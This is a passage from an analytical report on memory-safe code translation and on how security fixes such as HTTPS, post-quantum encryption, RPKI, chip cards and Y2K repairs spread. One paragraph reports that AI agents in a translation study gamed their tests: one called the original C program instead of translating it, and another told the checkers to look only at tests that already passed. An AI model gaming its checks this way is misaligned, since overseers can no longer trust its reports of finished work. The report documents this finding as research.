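Intel tried IDEAS on 80 small projects that the evaluators had chosen for their difficult uses of memory. The translations passed all their tests for 75 projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and for 70 with GPT-5.4. Without feedback from the tests, the figures were 73 and 63.

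A much larger trial shows what can happen without such feedback. Arvinte and Cornelius used IDEAS to translate a command-line program built on libgit2, a library for managing versions of code, and deliberately left out the existing tests. The translation compiled and contained no unsafe code. Its help command worked, but other commands crashed immediately. The model had left some file operations as empty placeholders, which the compiler accepted. Repairing the program with an AI assistant took eight hours of a person's time and about $6.50. The repaired program completed the project's benchmark script and gave exactly the right output for one command on a real codebase, which is encouraging but far from a full test.

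Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, took on interpreters, programs that run code written in another language. Interpreters often handle code from strangers, and a feature such as error handling can be spread across many of their files. Their system, Reboot, works in three stages:

1. It removes features from the C program one or a few at a time, until only a minimal interpreter remains.
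2. It translates that minimal version into Rust.
3. It restores the features in the Rust version step by step, testing the whole program each time.

Separate AI agents write, test and review the code. A person intervened one to eleven times per program, for about five minutes each time. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost about $460 to $1,780.

| Translation | Size of original | Test results | Unsafe code |
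|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAS, 80 small projects | 150 to 3,000 lines each | Up to 75 projects passed all tests | None in the translated core, some in the layer that connects it to C |
| IDEAS, libgit2 program | About 112,000 lines | Compiled, but some commands crashed at first | None |
| Reboot, six interpreters | 6,332 to 23,271 lines each | 100% of supplied tests, 62% to 92% of unseen tests | None |
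| C2Rust, same six interpreters | 6,332 to 23,271 lines each | 100% of supplied tests on four programs, 98% and 0% on the others | Throughout |

The gap between supplied and unseen tests is the most important result in the table. Reboot could run the supplied tests repeatedly and keep working until they all passed. Wang and colleagues wrote the unseen tests separately and ran them only at the end. The translated JavaScript interpreter also passed 84 per cent of the tests in an official suite that the C version passes. Reboot used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older than the models in Intel's trials, so a newer model might do better.

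The agents sometimes tried to get around the tests. In a comparison run, Wang and colleagues asked the system to translate the largest interpreter without first removing features. The translating agent first called the original C program instead of translating it. In a second attempt, the managing agent told the checkers to look only at tests that already passed. Dividing the work into smaller steps made such behaviour rarer, but test results from an AI translator still need an independent check.

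Translation improved security substantially. Wang and colleagues put 20 known vulnerabilities back into the JavaScript interpreter, translated it, and ran the original attacks on both versions. The translation removed 14 of the vulnerabilities, and four others could at worst cause a less dangerous kind of failure. The remaining two let an attacker crash the program by exhausting its memory for nested calls, which safe Rust doesn't prevent. However, most of the translated interpreters were slower, typically taking 1.3 to 1.5 times as long per test.

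### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs outside a browser. Its developers wrote it mainly in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer, and they kept having to fix crashes and leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and makes the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

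Sumner spent about three hours with the model deciding how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. The model also worked out how long each piece of data should exist. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first copy's reasoning. When Sumner noticed a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code himself.

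Sumner merged the Rust version once it passed Bun's entire test suite on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The suite, which makes more than a million checks on some systems, is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. At list prices the AI would have cost about $165,000, and Sumner thinks the same job would have taken three engineers a year.

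About 4 per cent of Bun's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, mostly single lines that interact with C or C++. Bun also still has large components written in those languages, including its JavaScript engine, so a lot of its code remains memory-unsafe.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Zig ran an instruction inside a check, but Rust removes that kind of check from finished builds, so the instruction was removed too. Another fault let the program reach an old error from the Zig code and try to write past the end of a list. Rust stopped the program, but in Zig the same error would have corrupted memory on Mac and Linux, where Bun had turned off the checks that catch it to gain speed.

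The new version also fixed 128 bugs that Sumner could reproduce in the old one. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, found that a memory leak it had been struggling with was gone. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using the Rust version in June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy.

The general release, version 1.4, followed in August, about three months after the merge. In those months the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and fed the parsers 100 billion test inputs. It also added many features, so not all of the wait was due to the translation.

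Passing a million checks didn't guarantee identical behaviour, and more faults appeared after the release. In early September Bun published version 1.4.1, which fixed 202 issues, at least 14 of them labelled as things version 1.4.0 had broken. One made some web requests end too early, and another stopped programs from deleting folders. Two more issues involved memory that was freed too early or used after being freed, both where Bun connects to add-ons that are typically written in C or C++. *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026) fixed two further regressions a day later. The release notes don't separate faults in the translation from faults in the new features, and the Zig version had plenty of bugs too.

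Bun was an unusually favourable case. It had a huge test suite that worked whatever language Bun was written in, a maintainer who knew the code and wanted the change, and an owner with access to the newest model. Few neglected libraries have any of these.

### The Great Refactor

IFP wants to do the same for the open-source code that everyone else depends on. Its Great Refactor proposal, from August 2025, calls for a new non-profit to translate 100 million lines into Rust before 2030 for about $100 million. The US government would pay $50 million to $75 million, and technology companies would provide much of the rest. The non-profit would choose libraries that many programs use but few people maintain, translate them, check the results and persuade users to switch.

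The budget amounts to $1 a line, a thousandth of the industry estimate that Wallach cites. That now looks realistic for the AI work alone. Reboot cost 6 to 11 cents per line of C, and Bun cost about 31 cents per line of Zig. At Bun's rate, the AI bill for 100 million lines would be $31 million, which would use up roughly all of the 30 per cent or so of the budget that IFP allows for everything except expert staff. At Reboot's rate, it would use up much less.

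Human attention is much scarcer. The remaining $70 million would pay for about 50 experts for five years at $280,000 a year each. Each would be responsible for 2 million lines, or about 1,800 every working day. Nobody can review code carefully at that speed, and IFP itself says review has replaced translation as the main bottleneck. The project would therefore depend on automated evidence that the old and new versions behave the same.

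That evidence is hard to get. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. Tests can cover only a sample of the inputs, and Wallach points out that old codebases often lack good tests. He also asks what "equivalent" means when no document describes what the program should do. For example, the greeting program crashes if the user gives no name. A translation that prints an empty greeting instead is probably better, but it isn't equivalent, and some other program may rely on the old behaviour.

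AI can help write the missing tests. In Intel's trial, Claude Mythos Preview wrote tests for 68 small C libraries at an average cost of $13 each. On average, the tests exercised 88 per cent of the branches, the points where a program chooses between alternatives. When IDEAS used these tests as feedback, its translations were as good as those it made with tests written by experts. But none of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines, and running a branch once doesn't show that it works for every input.

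Someone also has to maintain the new code. Sumner says anyone who understood Bun's Zig code can understand the Rust version, because he kept the structure the same. But a volunteer who has maintained a C library for twenty years may not know Rust or want to learn it. If that volunteer keeps working on the C version, the translation becomes a second library that needs its own maintainers and can fall behind on fixes and features. IFP plans to involve maintainers from the start and give them AI tools and documentation, but they can still reject the result.

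Users then have to switch to the Rust version. Existing programs call the library through a C interface, so the Rust version usually needs a connecting layer with some unsafe code. If the distributors that package Linux and its software made the Rust version their default, many users would get it without doing anything, much as hosting companies' customers got HTTPS. IFP wants to persuade distributors to do this, but acknowledges that critical infrastructure often runs on outdated software even when a safer version exists.

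It is also unclear how much old code is worth translating. IFP estimates that its project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Preventing one is then worth $27,000 on average, so the estimate implies about 74,000 memory flaws in the 100 million lines, or 740 per million lines. That is not far below Android's historical figure for C and C++. Mature code should contain fewer if its flaws have decayed as Android's seem to have. However, IFP is aiming at neglected libraries, where flaws may have decayed much less, and AI tools could make the remaining ones easier for attackers to find.

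Newer hardware could further reduce the benefit of rewriting code. The iPhone 17 and recent Macs can tag each block of memory and each pointer, and they halt a program that uses a pointer on a block with a different tag. This protects C code without a rewrite, but only on devices that have the hardware.

A smaller programme could start with the code most exposed to attackers. IFP and Wallach both give parsers high priority. Parsers for common formats appear in many programs, and developers can often replace one without changing the rest of the program, as Chromium's developers did. A memory-safe parser can still misread a file, though, and the rest of the program may make security decisions based on the parser's output.

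## What did the fastest transitions have in common?

HTTPS spread to most of the web in about five years, while DNSSEC is still uncommon after two decades. The same technology can also spread at very different speeds, as MFA did on Twitter and GitHub.

| | HTTPS | MFA | DNSSEC | IPv6 | Memory-safe languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Site operators or their hosts | Services, then account holders | Domain owners and operators of lookup servers | Network operators, device makers, websites | Each project's developers |
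| Does a lone adopter benefit? | Yes | Yes | Little | Little, unless short of addresses | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | Browser makers and large hosts | Each service, for its own users | None for most domains | None worldwide | The owner of each codebase |
| Cost to adopt | Small since free certificates | A few minutes each, plus support | Setup and continuing key changes | Running two systems or translating between them | Low for new code, high for old code |
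| What breaks | Parts of some old pages | Users who lose their second step | The whole site, after a key mistake | Connections to IPv4-only systems, without translation | Translated code may behave differently |
| Deadline | Browser makers' dates for warnings | Some services' own dates | None for most owners | None for most networks | None for most projects |
| Outcome | Over 90% of Chrome page loads by about 2020 | 70% of Okta's workforce users, January 2025 | 7% of domain names, 2025 | 50% of Google's users, 2026 | Memory errors below 20% of Android's flaws in 2025, from 76% in 2019 |

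The adoption figures are percentages of different things, so they rank the transitions only roughly. For example, heise online's *Cloudflare Report* puts IPv6 at under a third of requests in 2025 where both IPv4 and IPv6 were available, well below the share Google measured among its users.

The fast rollouts needed few independent decisions. A handful of browser makers and hosting companies could change most of the web, and Google could choose the language for its own Android code. DNSSEC, by contrast, needs millions of domain owners to act, and most have never had to think about it.

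Having fewer decision-makers can speed adoption because one company is much easier to persuade than 1,000 site owners, and it can afford specialists to do the work. The number of decision-makers alone doesn't change the average outcome. If each of 1,000 owners has a 10 per cent chance of adopting this year, about 100 sites will adopt, and the average is the same if one company with a 10 per cent chance decides for all 1,000. When a connection is safe only if three parties have each adopted, their chances multiply, so if each independently has a 50 per cent chance of having adopted, only one connection in eight is safe.

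Since these five cases suggested the explanation, they can't also test it. Post-quantum encryption, email authentication, internet routing and payment cards can.

### Post-quantum encryption

A large enough quantum computer could break two parts of an HTTPS connection. One is key agreement, in which the browser and the site settle on a secret key for encrypting what follows. The other is the digital signature on the site's certificate. No existing quantum computer can break either. Key agreement seemed more urgent because an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it later, while a forged certificate is useful only once the quantum computer exists.

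Google began testing a post-quantum version in Chrome in July 2016, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). The new keys were larger than the old ones, and some connections failed because network equipment had been built on the assumption that a browser's first message would always fit in one packet. Cloudflare thinks Chrome could have begun its rollout about five years earlier if not for these failures.

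Cloudflare switched on post-quantum key agreement for nearly all its customers in October 2022, but in early 2024 only 1.8 per cent of clients supported it. Chrome made it the default on desktop that March. Firefox and Chrome for Android followed in November, and Apple began its rollout in autumn 2025. By late October 2025, more than half of human traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum key agreement. Cloudflare (2026) reported that the share had passed 65 per cent by April 2026. It later reached 73 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*.

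Browser users didn't have to decide anything. Adoption of post-quantum cryptography has been much lower among servers that their owners run themselves. *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* (Haque, Vinberg and colleagues, 2026) tested 10,000 internet addresses for each of seven protocols. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026) tested 32,011 domains, many of which probably rely on large networks such as Cloudflare to handle their visitors' connections.

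| Where | Date | Share with post-quantum protection |
|---|---|---|
| Key agreement, human traffic to Cloudflare | Late 2026 | 73% |
| Key agreement, 32,011 domains | June 2026 | 49.3% |
| Key agreement, servers behind Cloudflare | Late 2026 | 18% |
| Key agreement, HTTPS servers tested directly | November 2026 | 9.1% |
| Key agreement, company directory servers | November 2026 | 7.39% |
| Key agreement, five email and remote-access protocols | November 2026 | Under 1% each |
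| Certificates, 32,011 domains | June 2026 | 0% |

The share among servers behind Cloudflare is catching up. It rose from 0.5 per cent in 2023 to 3.7 per cent in October 2025 and 18 per cent about a year later. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, made the new method its default in April 2025, so servers can now get it through an ordinary software update. Links between company sites took longer, which Cloudflare attributes to specialised hardware and the need for different makers' products to work together.

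The certificates are a harder test of the explanation because the same gatekeepers have made much less progress on them. Post-quantum signatures are much larger than current ones, and certificate authorities need new hardware and audits before they can issue them. A site must also keep an old certificate for visitors whose browsers can't read the new one. Even with a new certificate, the site isn't fully protected. Chromium's *Post-Quantum HTTPS Authentication Roadmap* explains that an attacker with a quantum computer could forge an old-style certificate for the site as long as browsers accept them. Full protection has to wait until every site has moved to the new certificates.

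Cloudflare's post-quantum upgrade of its own network shows that one decision can still leave a lot of work. In 2023 the company asked every engineering team to pause its other work, list the connections its products used and upgrade them. Most upgrades were simple, and software updates had already made some of them, but teams needed time to discover this. Cloudflare calls the whole effort by far its biggest post-quantum task, and some connections had still not been upgraded in October 2025.

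### Rules for sending email

An email can claim to come from any address. Three standards, all available by 2012, help the receiving service check the claim:

1. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of servers that may send its email.
2. DKIM adds a digital signature, which the receiver checks with a key from the domain's DNS records.
3. DMARC checks that the domain confirmed by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the visible "From" address. It also lets the owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail, treat them as suspicious or take no special action.

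In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for all email to Gmail addresses. Unauthenticated messages fell by 75 per cent, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Google and Yahoo then announced stricter rules for bulk senders. From February 2024, anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts had to use all three authentication standards (SPF, DKIM and DMARC).

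Senders responded quickly to the rules. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* counted 2.5 million domains that newly set up authentication or a DMARC policy in the first sixty days of 2024. It also cites Google's report of a 65 per cent fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024. Valimail sells email authentication, so it has an interest in the rules' success. Google's figures count messages rather than senders, so a few very large senders could account for much of the fall.

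Two companies made the rules, but each sender had to make its own changes, so this case resembles GitHub's login rule more than a new browser default. Senders acted because their messages might otherwise go undelivered. This pressure worked better on large senders than on small ones. In a survey by the email company Mailgun, 36.9 per cent of senders said they weren't familiar with the new requirements. Enforcement was gradual. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says Gmail stepped up its rejections of non-compliant messages in November 2025, 21 months after the rules took effect.

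Many senders may have done only the minimum. Google accepts a DMARC policy that lets a domain's owner see reports of forged mail but asks receivers to take no special action against it.

### Checking internet routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If a network wrongly announces someone else's addresses, other networks may send it traffic meant for the real owner. RPKI, a system of signed records that the regional address registries introduced in 2011, helps prevent this. The holder of a block of addresses signs a record naming the network that may announce it, and other networks reject announcements that contradict the record.

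NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* reported in 2024 that signing had reached half of IPv4 routes worldwide, which took about 13 years. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) puts the share at 60.3 per cent in February 2026. Some countries have moved far faster. Indonesia's share rose from 66 to more than 90 per cent in three months, according to APNIC's *Securing Indonesia’s Internet* (2025).

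China's signed share rose even faster, from 4 per cent to 81 per cent between April and July 2026, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. The national registry, CNNIC, published the records for the country's main internet providers, and its count of individual authorisations rose from 2,336 to 95,535. The number in one file, for China Mobile's backbone network, rose from 69 to 19,975.

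This strongly supports the explanation, because the technology was the same before and after April 2026. The work evidently took only months once one organisation did it for many networks, and it raised the signed share for Asia and Oceania from 55 to 77 per cent.

Checking has spread less than signing. APNIC found checking at 26.6 per cent of its measurement points. The share ranged from 61.3 per cent in the North American registry's region to 13.2 per cent in APNIC's own. Signing carries little risk and has good tools, whereas a network that starts rejecting routes may cut off legitimate traffic. With DNSSEC, checking has spread further than signing, because a few internet providers can switch it on for millions of people.

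Checking routes can give considerable protection even when few networks do it, if the largest ones are among them. Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely spread beyond a third of the internet, and NANOG credits this mainly to the largest backbone providers, which carry traffic between other networks. When these providers reject an invalid route, many smaller networks never receive it.

But RPKI doesn't stop every routing attack. An attacker can still put the legitimate network's number at the end of a false path. A newer safeguard, ASPA, lets a network list the providers its traffic should pass through, so other networks can detect some false paths. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found that only about 0.5 per cent of networks had published such a list.

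### Chip cards in American shops

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate, whereas a chip generates a different code each time. American shops adopted chip readers years after European ones, under a penalty set by the card networks.

Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually paid when someone used a counterfeit copy in a shop. That month, the card networks shifted the loss to whichever side had failed to upgrade to chips. If a criminal copied the stripe of a chip card and used the copy at a shop that couldn't read chips, the shop's side now paid. Visa had announced the change four years earlier, in August 2011.

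Visa counted about 392,000 US shop locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015. By 2019 about 3.7 million did, roughly 80 per cent of all US shop locations. If the total number of locations was the same in 2015, the starting share was between 8 and 9 per cent. A logistic curve through these figures takes nearly five years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, similar to the time for HTTPS.

This is a problem for the simple explanation, because millions of shop owners made their own decisions. They had to buy equipment, and many waited months for the tests required before they could use it. But owners who upgraded immediately stopped paying for counterfeit card fraud, whatever other shops did, and the remaining shops became more attractive targets as others upgraded. The number of decision-makers matters less when each has a strong reason of its own to act.

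The card networks postponed the liability shift for fuel pumps from 2017 to 2020, and then to April 2021. Many petrol stations kept stripe readers during the delay. They may have done so because they faced no penalty, but the higher cost of replacing readers in pumps could explain it equally well.

Visa reported that by March 2019, counterfeit fraud had fallen 87 per cent at merchants that had upgraded to chip readers. Criminals turned to purchases that didn't use the chip. According to Federal Reserve figures, in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Total card fraud therefore rose in the first full year after the shift.

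### The year 2000 repair

Of all modern repairs to computer systems, the work done before 1 January 2000 most closely resembles a society-wide hardening effort. Many programs stored years as two digits to save space. In 2000, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. The same fault could cause errors in pensions, loan payments and expiry dates.

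Programmers could expand every year to four digits, but this meant changing stored data as well as code. Many used a cheaper method called windowing, in which the program treats, for example, 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049 and 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999. This postponed the problem until the end of the window. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, advised agencies to expect at least half the work of fixing their systems to be testing.

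The White House's Office of Management and Budget collected progress reports from the 24 largest departments and agencies. The reports gave counts of "mission-critical" systems, those an agency needed to do its main work.

| Date | Mission-critical federal systems ready for 2000 |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
| November 1997 | 27% |
| May 1998 | 40% |
| November 1998 | 61% |
| May 1999 | 93% |
| December 1999 | Over 99% |

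Progress accelerated as the date approached. Readiness rose by 19 percentage points in the year to May 1998 and by 53 in the following year. In the logistic formula, the steepness k increased from about 0.9 to about 3. The government had set its own target of March 1999, nine months before the real deadline, and readiness had reached about 92 per cent by then.

Part of the rise in the percentage of ready systems came from a shrinking total. Agencies listed about 8,600 mission-critical systems in November 1997 but only about 6,200 in May 1999, having retired some and reclassified others as less important. Retiring a system removes its faults, but reclassifying it does not. Over that period, the number of ready systems grew about two and a half times, while the percentage grew almost three and a half times.

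The series also begins late. Programmers had known about the problem for decades, and the Social Security Administration started its repairs in 1989. A series that started with the first warnings would show a long wait and then a rapid climb.

The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion fixing the Y2K bug, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates ran from $300 billion to $600 billion. Few serious failures followed. The Pentagon lost some satellite intelligence for a few days. In Sheffield, England, a program miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

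People still disagree about whether there were few failures because the work succeeded or because much of it was unnecessary. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that countries and small organisations that had done little also had few problems, and that many systems could safely have been repaired only after they failed. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on old custom-built software and used products that American companies had already fixed. This reply is more convincing for a bank's central systems than for a small shop's computer, which its owner could often repair in a day. The dispute makes the benefit per dollar uncertain, but agencies made the repairs at the reported speed either way.

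The repair was also easier than hardening in some ways. Everyone knew the deadline, and nobody could postpone it. Technicians could set a test machine's clock forward to see whether the machine failed. No attacker was adapting to the repairs, and most organisations needed to make them only once.

### Which accelerators worked?

The year 2000 repair and the switch to chip cards show that many independent organisations can act within a few years. These organisations had a strong private reason to act and a deadline, both of which most domain owners lack. The number of separate decisions a transition requires is therefore a good guide to its speed mainly when those deciding have little reason to act.

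The evidence is strongest for defaults. Cloudflare's servers supported post-quantum key agreement for well over a year while almost nobody used it, and most of the growth came after browsers switched it on by default. Firefox's change of default for HTTPS and the automatic replacement of the DNSSEC root key are further examples. A default can work only where an organisation can change the software remotely and the change rarely causes trouble. Cloudflare found in tests that the faster way of starting post-quantum connections to its customers' servers would have broken 0.05 per cent of connections. The company considered that too many and used a slower method.

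There is also good evidence that penalizing non-adopters speeds adoption. The email rules, the chip-card shift and GitHub's lockouts all produced quick changes, even though the people affected had to do real work. None of these cases had a proper control group, but optional versions of the same technologies had existed for years and spread slowly. Penalties require someone who can impose them, and they work poorly on systems that nobody maintains.

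Free automation seems to help most when people already have a reason to adopt a technology. Let's Encrypt arrived when browsers and customers were starting to demand HTTPS. RPKI, by contrast, had free signing tools for years before most routes had a signed record. Automation also lets one decision cover many networks, as it did when CNNIC signed records on their behalf.

Legal deadlines have a mixed record. The 2015 order to US federal agencies probably sped up their move to HTTPS. But browsers adopted post-quantum key agreement years before government deadlines, most of which fell between 2030 and 2035. A later US executive order set a 2030 deadline, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*, but it is too early to see its effect on the organisations that haven't moved. Deadlines can also slip, as those for fuel pumps did.

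Of the possible common factors, visible disasters have the weakest evidence. Snowden's disclosures probably helped HTTPS spread, but most domain owners didn't adopt DNSSEC after Kaminsky's DNS attack in 2008. Thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target in 2013, which increased the pressure for chip cards, but Visa had set its date for the switch two years earlier. China had a major routing leak in 2010 but didn't sign most of its routes until 2026.

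Warnings may work better when a remedy is ready. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged agencies to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption because AI companies had found weaknesses in current methods. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA and two other government bodies also said these advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The weaknesses remain secret, and a US official said they were separate from the theoretical findings Anthropic had published that week, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Cloudflare has since brought its plan for post-quantum certificates forward from 2029 to 2027, citing AI and the NSA's advice.

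### Were the fast cases simply easier?

HTTPS and post-quantum key agreement may have spread quickly because they were easy to adopt, rather than because gatekeepers pushed them. Gatekeepers tend to wait until a change is easy. Chrome spent years getting equipment makers to fix their products before it turned on post-quantum key agreement, and it labelled every HTTP page "not secure" only after most page loads had moved to HTTPS. A list of gatekeepers' successes therefore leaves out changes they considered too disruptive to attempt.

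The certificates support this objection. They involve the same browsers, websites and quantum threat as key agreement, yet their adoption was zero in the 2026 scan. The gatekeepers could not remove the technical difficulties by deciding to act. There was also less reason to hurry, because Cloudflare saw little value in replacing certificates until a quantum computer seemed close.

But adoption has varied widely even within one technology, where difficulty is roughly constant. Signing a route was no harder for Chinese networks in March 2026 than in July. Adding a second login step was much the same task on Twitter, where most users ignored it, as on GitHub, where most contributors complied. GitHub's contributors are more skilled, so that comparison isn't perfect, but ease alone can't account for such large differences. Technical difficulty seems to limit how fast a rollout can go, and the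 number and motives of the decision-makers determine how close it gets to that limit.

### The price of relying on gatekeepers

An organisation that can speed up a change can also delay it or choose its form. Google (2026) said that Chrome had no immediate plan to accept conventional certificates with post-quantum signatures, and that Google was working with other organisations on a more compact design, Merkle Tree Certificates. Google has a good technical reason, because a conventional post-quantum connection exchanges about 15 kilobytes of data, according to Tom's Hardware, which is enough to slow it noticeably. But a website that wanted a conventional post-quantum certificate would have little use for it if the leading browser rejected it. Gmail and Yahoo have similar power over email, because a sender who disagrees with their rules can't realistically avoid their users.

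Central control also makes some mistakes larger. In Taiwan, where signed records covered 98.5 per cent of addresses, all the route records expired during an outage of several hours, APRICOT (2025) reported. Traffic continued because networks still accept a route that has no record. A wrong record is more dangerous than a missing one. When North Korea introduced a record for its four IPv4 routes, a misconfiguration took the whole country offline, Kentik reports. An error in China Mobile's single large file could affect far more people.

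Post-quantum key agreement has its own single point of failure, because nearly everyone has adopted the same algorithm, ML-KEM. In April 2024 Yilei Chen claimed to have found a quantum attack on problems closely related to the one ML-KEM relies on, and experts took ten days to find the error. If ML-KEM failed, connections would lose their protection against quantum computers until the same few companies could agree on a replacement and distribute it. Connections would keep their previous protection against ordinary computers, because browsers combine ML-KEM with the older method.

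## How long does a finished fix take to reach the machines in use?

Operators of the largest websites often install an urgent security fix within a day of its release, but other machines go months without it and some never get it. A gatekeeper can shorten the delay only on machines that it can update remotely. For many servers, routers and industrial devices, the owner has to notice the fix, test it and install it.

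### From a reported flaw to a safe machine

Suppose someone finds a flaw in an open-source library that a hospital's server uses. Several people have to act before the server is safe:

1. The finder reports the flaw to the library's maintainers.
2. The maintainers write a fix and release a new version.
3. The distributor of the server's operating system, or the maker of another product that contains the library, puts the fix into its own next update.
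4. The hospital's IT staff test the update to see whether it breaks anything.
5. They install it.
6. They restart the affected programs, because a running program keeps the old code in memory.

The hospital can't hurry the maintainers, and the maintainers can't make the hospital install anything.

Maintainers usually answer quickly. For flaws that Project Glasswing reported in 2026, the security firm Tuskira found a median acknowledgement time of about five hours, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. Writing a fix takes longer. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) found a median of 117 days between a flaw's publication and the first safe release among libraries from the Apache project. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a broader count of 3,094 vulnerabilities, of which 26.4 per cent had no patch 30 days after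 disclosure. During these delays, both users and attackers knew about the flaw, but users had no fix to install.

A finished fix then has to spread through the products that contain the code. Tuskira notes that one flaw in ImageMagick, a program for processing images, can affect 18 or more other packages. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* also cites an earlier study that found gaps of up to 118 days between patch releases, with a median of 11 days.

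Tuskira estimates that testing takes two to six weeks for ordinary packages, and longer for embedded or regulated systems. Fixes are tested carefully because they can cause new problems. For example, a stricter input check can reject data that the program used to accept, and a bad update can cause an outage. Tuskira estimates that it takes three to five months to get from the private report to an installed fix. This estimate is based on typical delays at each step, so it's less reliable than a measurement of real machines.

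### Heartbleed

One of the best measurements comes from Heartbleed, a flaw that the OpenSSL project disclosed in April 2014. Two computers with an encrypted connection can check that it still works by having one send a short message and the other send it back. The sender states the message's length, and vulnerable versions of OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive that much of the server's memory, which might contain passwords or the private key behind the site's certificate.

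*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, reports repeated scans of Alexa's million most popular sites and random samples of all public IPv4 addresses, starting two days after the disclosure. The researchers tested servers by sending an empty message with a stated length of zero. Repaired servers ignore this message, while vulnerable ones send back only meaningless padding, so the test exposed no private data.

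| Time since disclosure | Vulnerable HTTPS sites in Alexa's top million | Vulnerable HTTPS servers at all IPv4 addresses |
|---|---|---|
| At disclosure | 24% to 55% (estimate) | No estimate |
| 2 days | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| About 8 weeks | 3.1% | 1.9% |

The scanner sometimes timed out and recorded a vulnerable server as safe. It missed roughly 7 to 10 per cent of servers this way, so the true figures were slightly higher.

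Site operators fixed between half and four-fifths of the vulnerable popular sites in the first two days. All but five of Alexa's top 100 were safe within 24 hours. The number of vulnerable sites levelled off after about two weeks and barely changed in May. If it had kept halving every two days, fewer than one site in 10,000 would have been vulnerable by the end of April.

A curve like this appears whenever some owners are much slower than others to apply a fix. Suppose 100 machines have a flaw. Seventy-five belong to attentive owners, who fix half of their remaining vulnerable machines every two days, and 25 belong to owners who take 200 days to fix half. About 24 machines are still vulnerable after two weeks, and 21 after eight weeks. The repair takes much longer to finish than its first two weeks suggest, because by then almost all the vulnerable machines belong to the slow owners.

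Embedded devices such as printers, firewalls and security cameras made up 56 per cent of the 588,686 machines still vulnerable in a scan of the whole IPv4 internet on 24 April. Their owners probably had no way to patch many of them. The pace of patching also depended heavily on a few companies. Two days after disclosure, ten networks, most of them run by hosting or cloud companies, held 57 per cent of the vulnerable HTTPS servers but under 9 per cent of all HTTPS servers. When several of those companies patched their machines on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of the whole internet fell from 4.6 to 2.6 per cent in a day.

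Durumeric and colleagues then ran an experiment on the machines that were still vulnerable. They found contact addresses for the operators, leaving out embedded devices, and split the contacts randomly into two groups. They emailed the first group on 28 April and the second on 7 May. Just before the second mailing, 39.5 per cent of the first group had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8 per cent of the second. Both groups later reached about 57 per cent.

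A single email increased patching by almost half, three weeks into the Heartbleed crisis, which had made headlines worldwide. Ignorance of the bug doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since all 17 operators who answered a short survey already knew about it. Most explained that they didn't control the machines in question or that their own scans had missed them. But the sample is small, and people who answer surveys are probably more diligent than most.

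Installing the patch didn't finish the job. An attacker who had already copied a site's private key could go on impersonating the site, so operators also needed a new key, a new certificate and the cancellation (revocation) of the old one. The month's results for the popular sites that were still vulnerable after two days work out roughly like this:

| Step taken within a month | Out of 1,000 sites |
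|---|---|
| Installed the patch | 730 |
| Replaced the certificate | 101 |
| Replaced the certificate and the key | 87 |
| Replaced the certificate and revoked the old one | 19 |

These sites had missed the first two days, so they were slower than average. But *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), a separate study of all the affected certificates on popular sites, still found that after three weeks 73 per cent had not been replaced and 87 per cent had not been revoked. Revocations also dropped sharply at weekends, which suggests that people were doing much of the work by hand. Short-lived, automatically renewed certificates have since become common and would limit the damage today, provided each renewal creates a new key.

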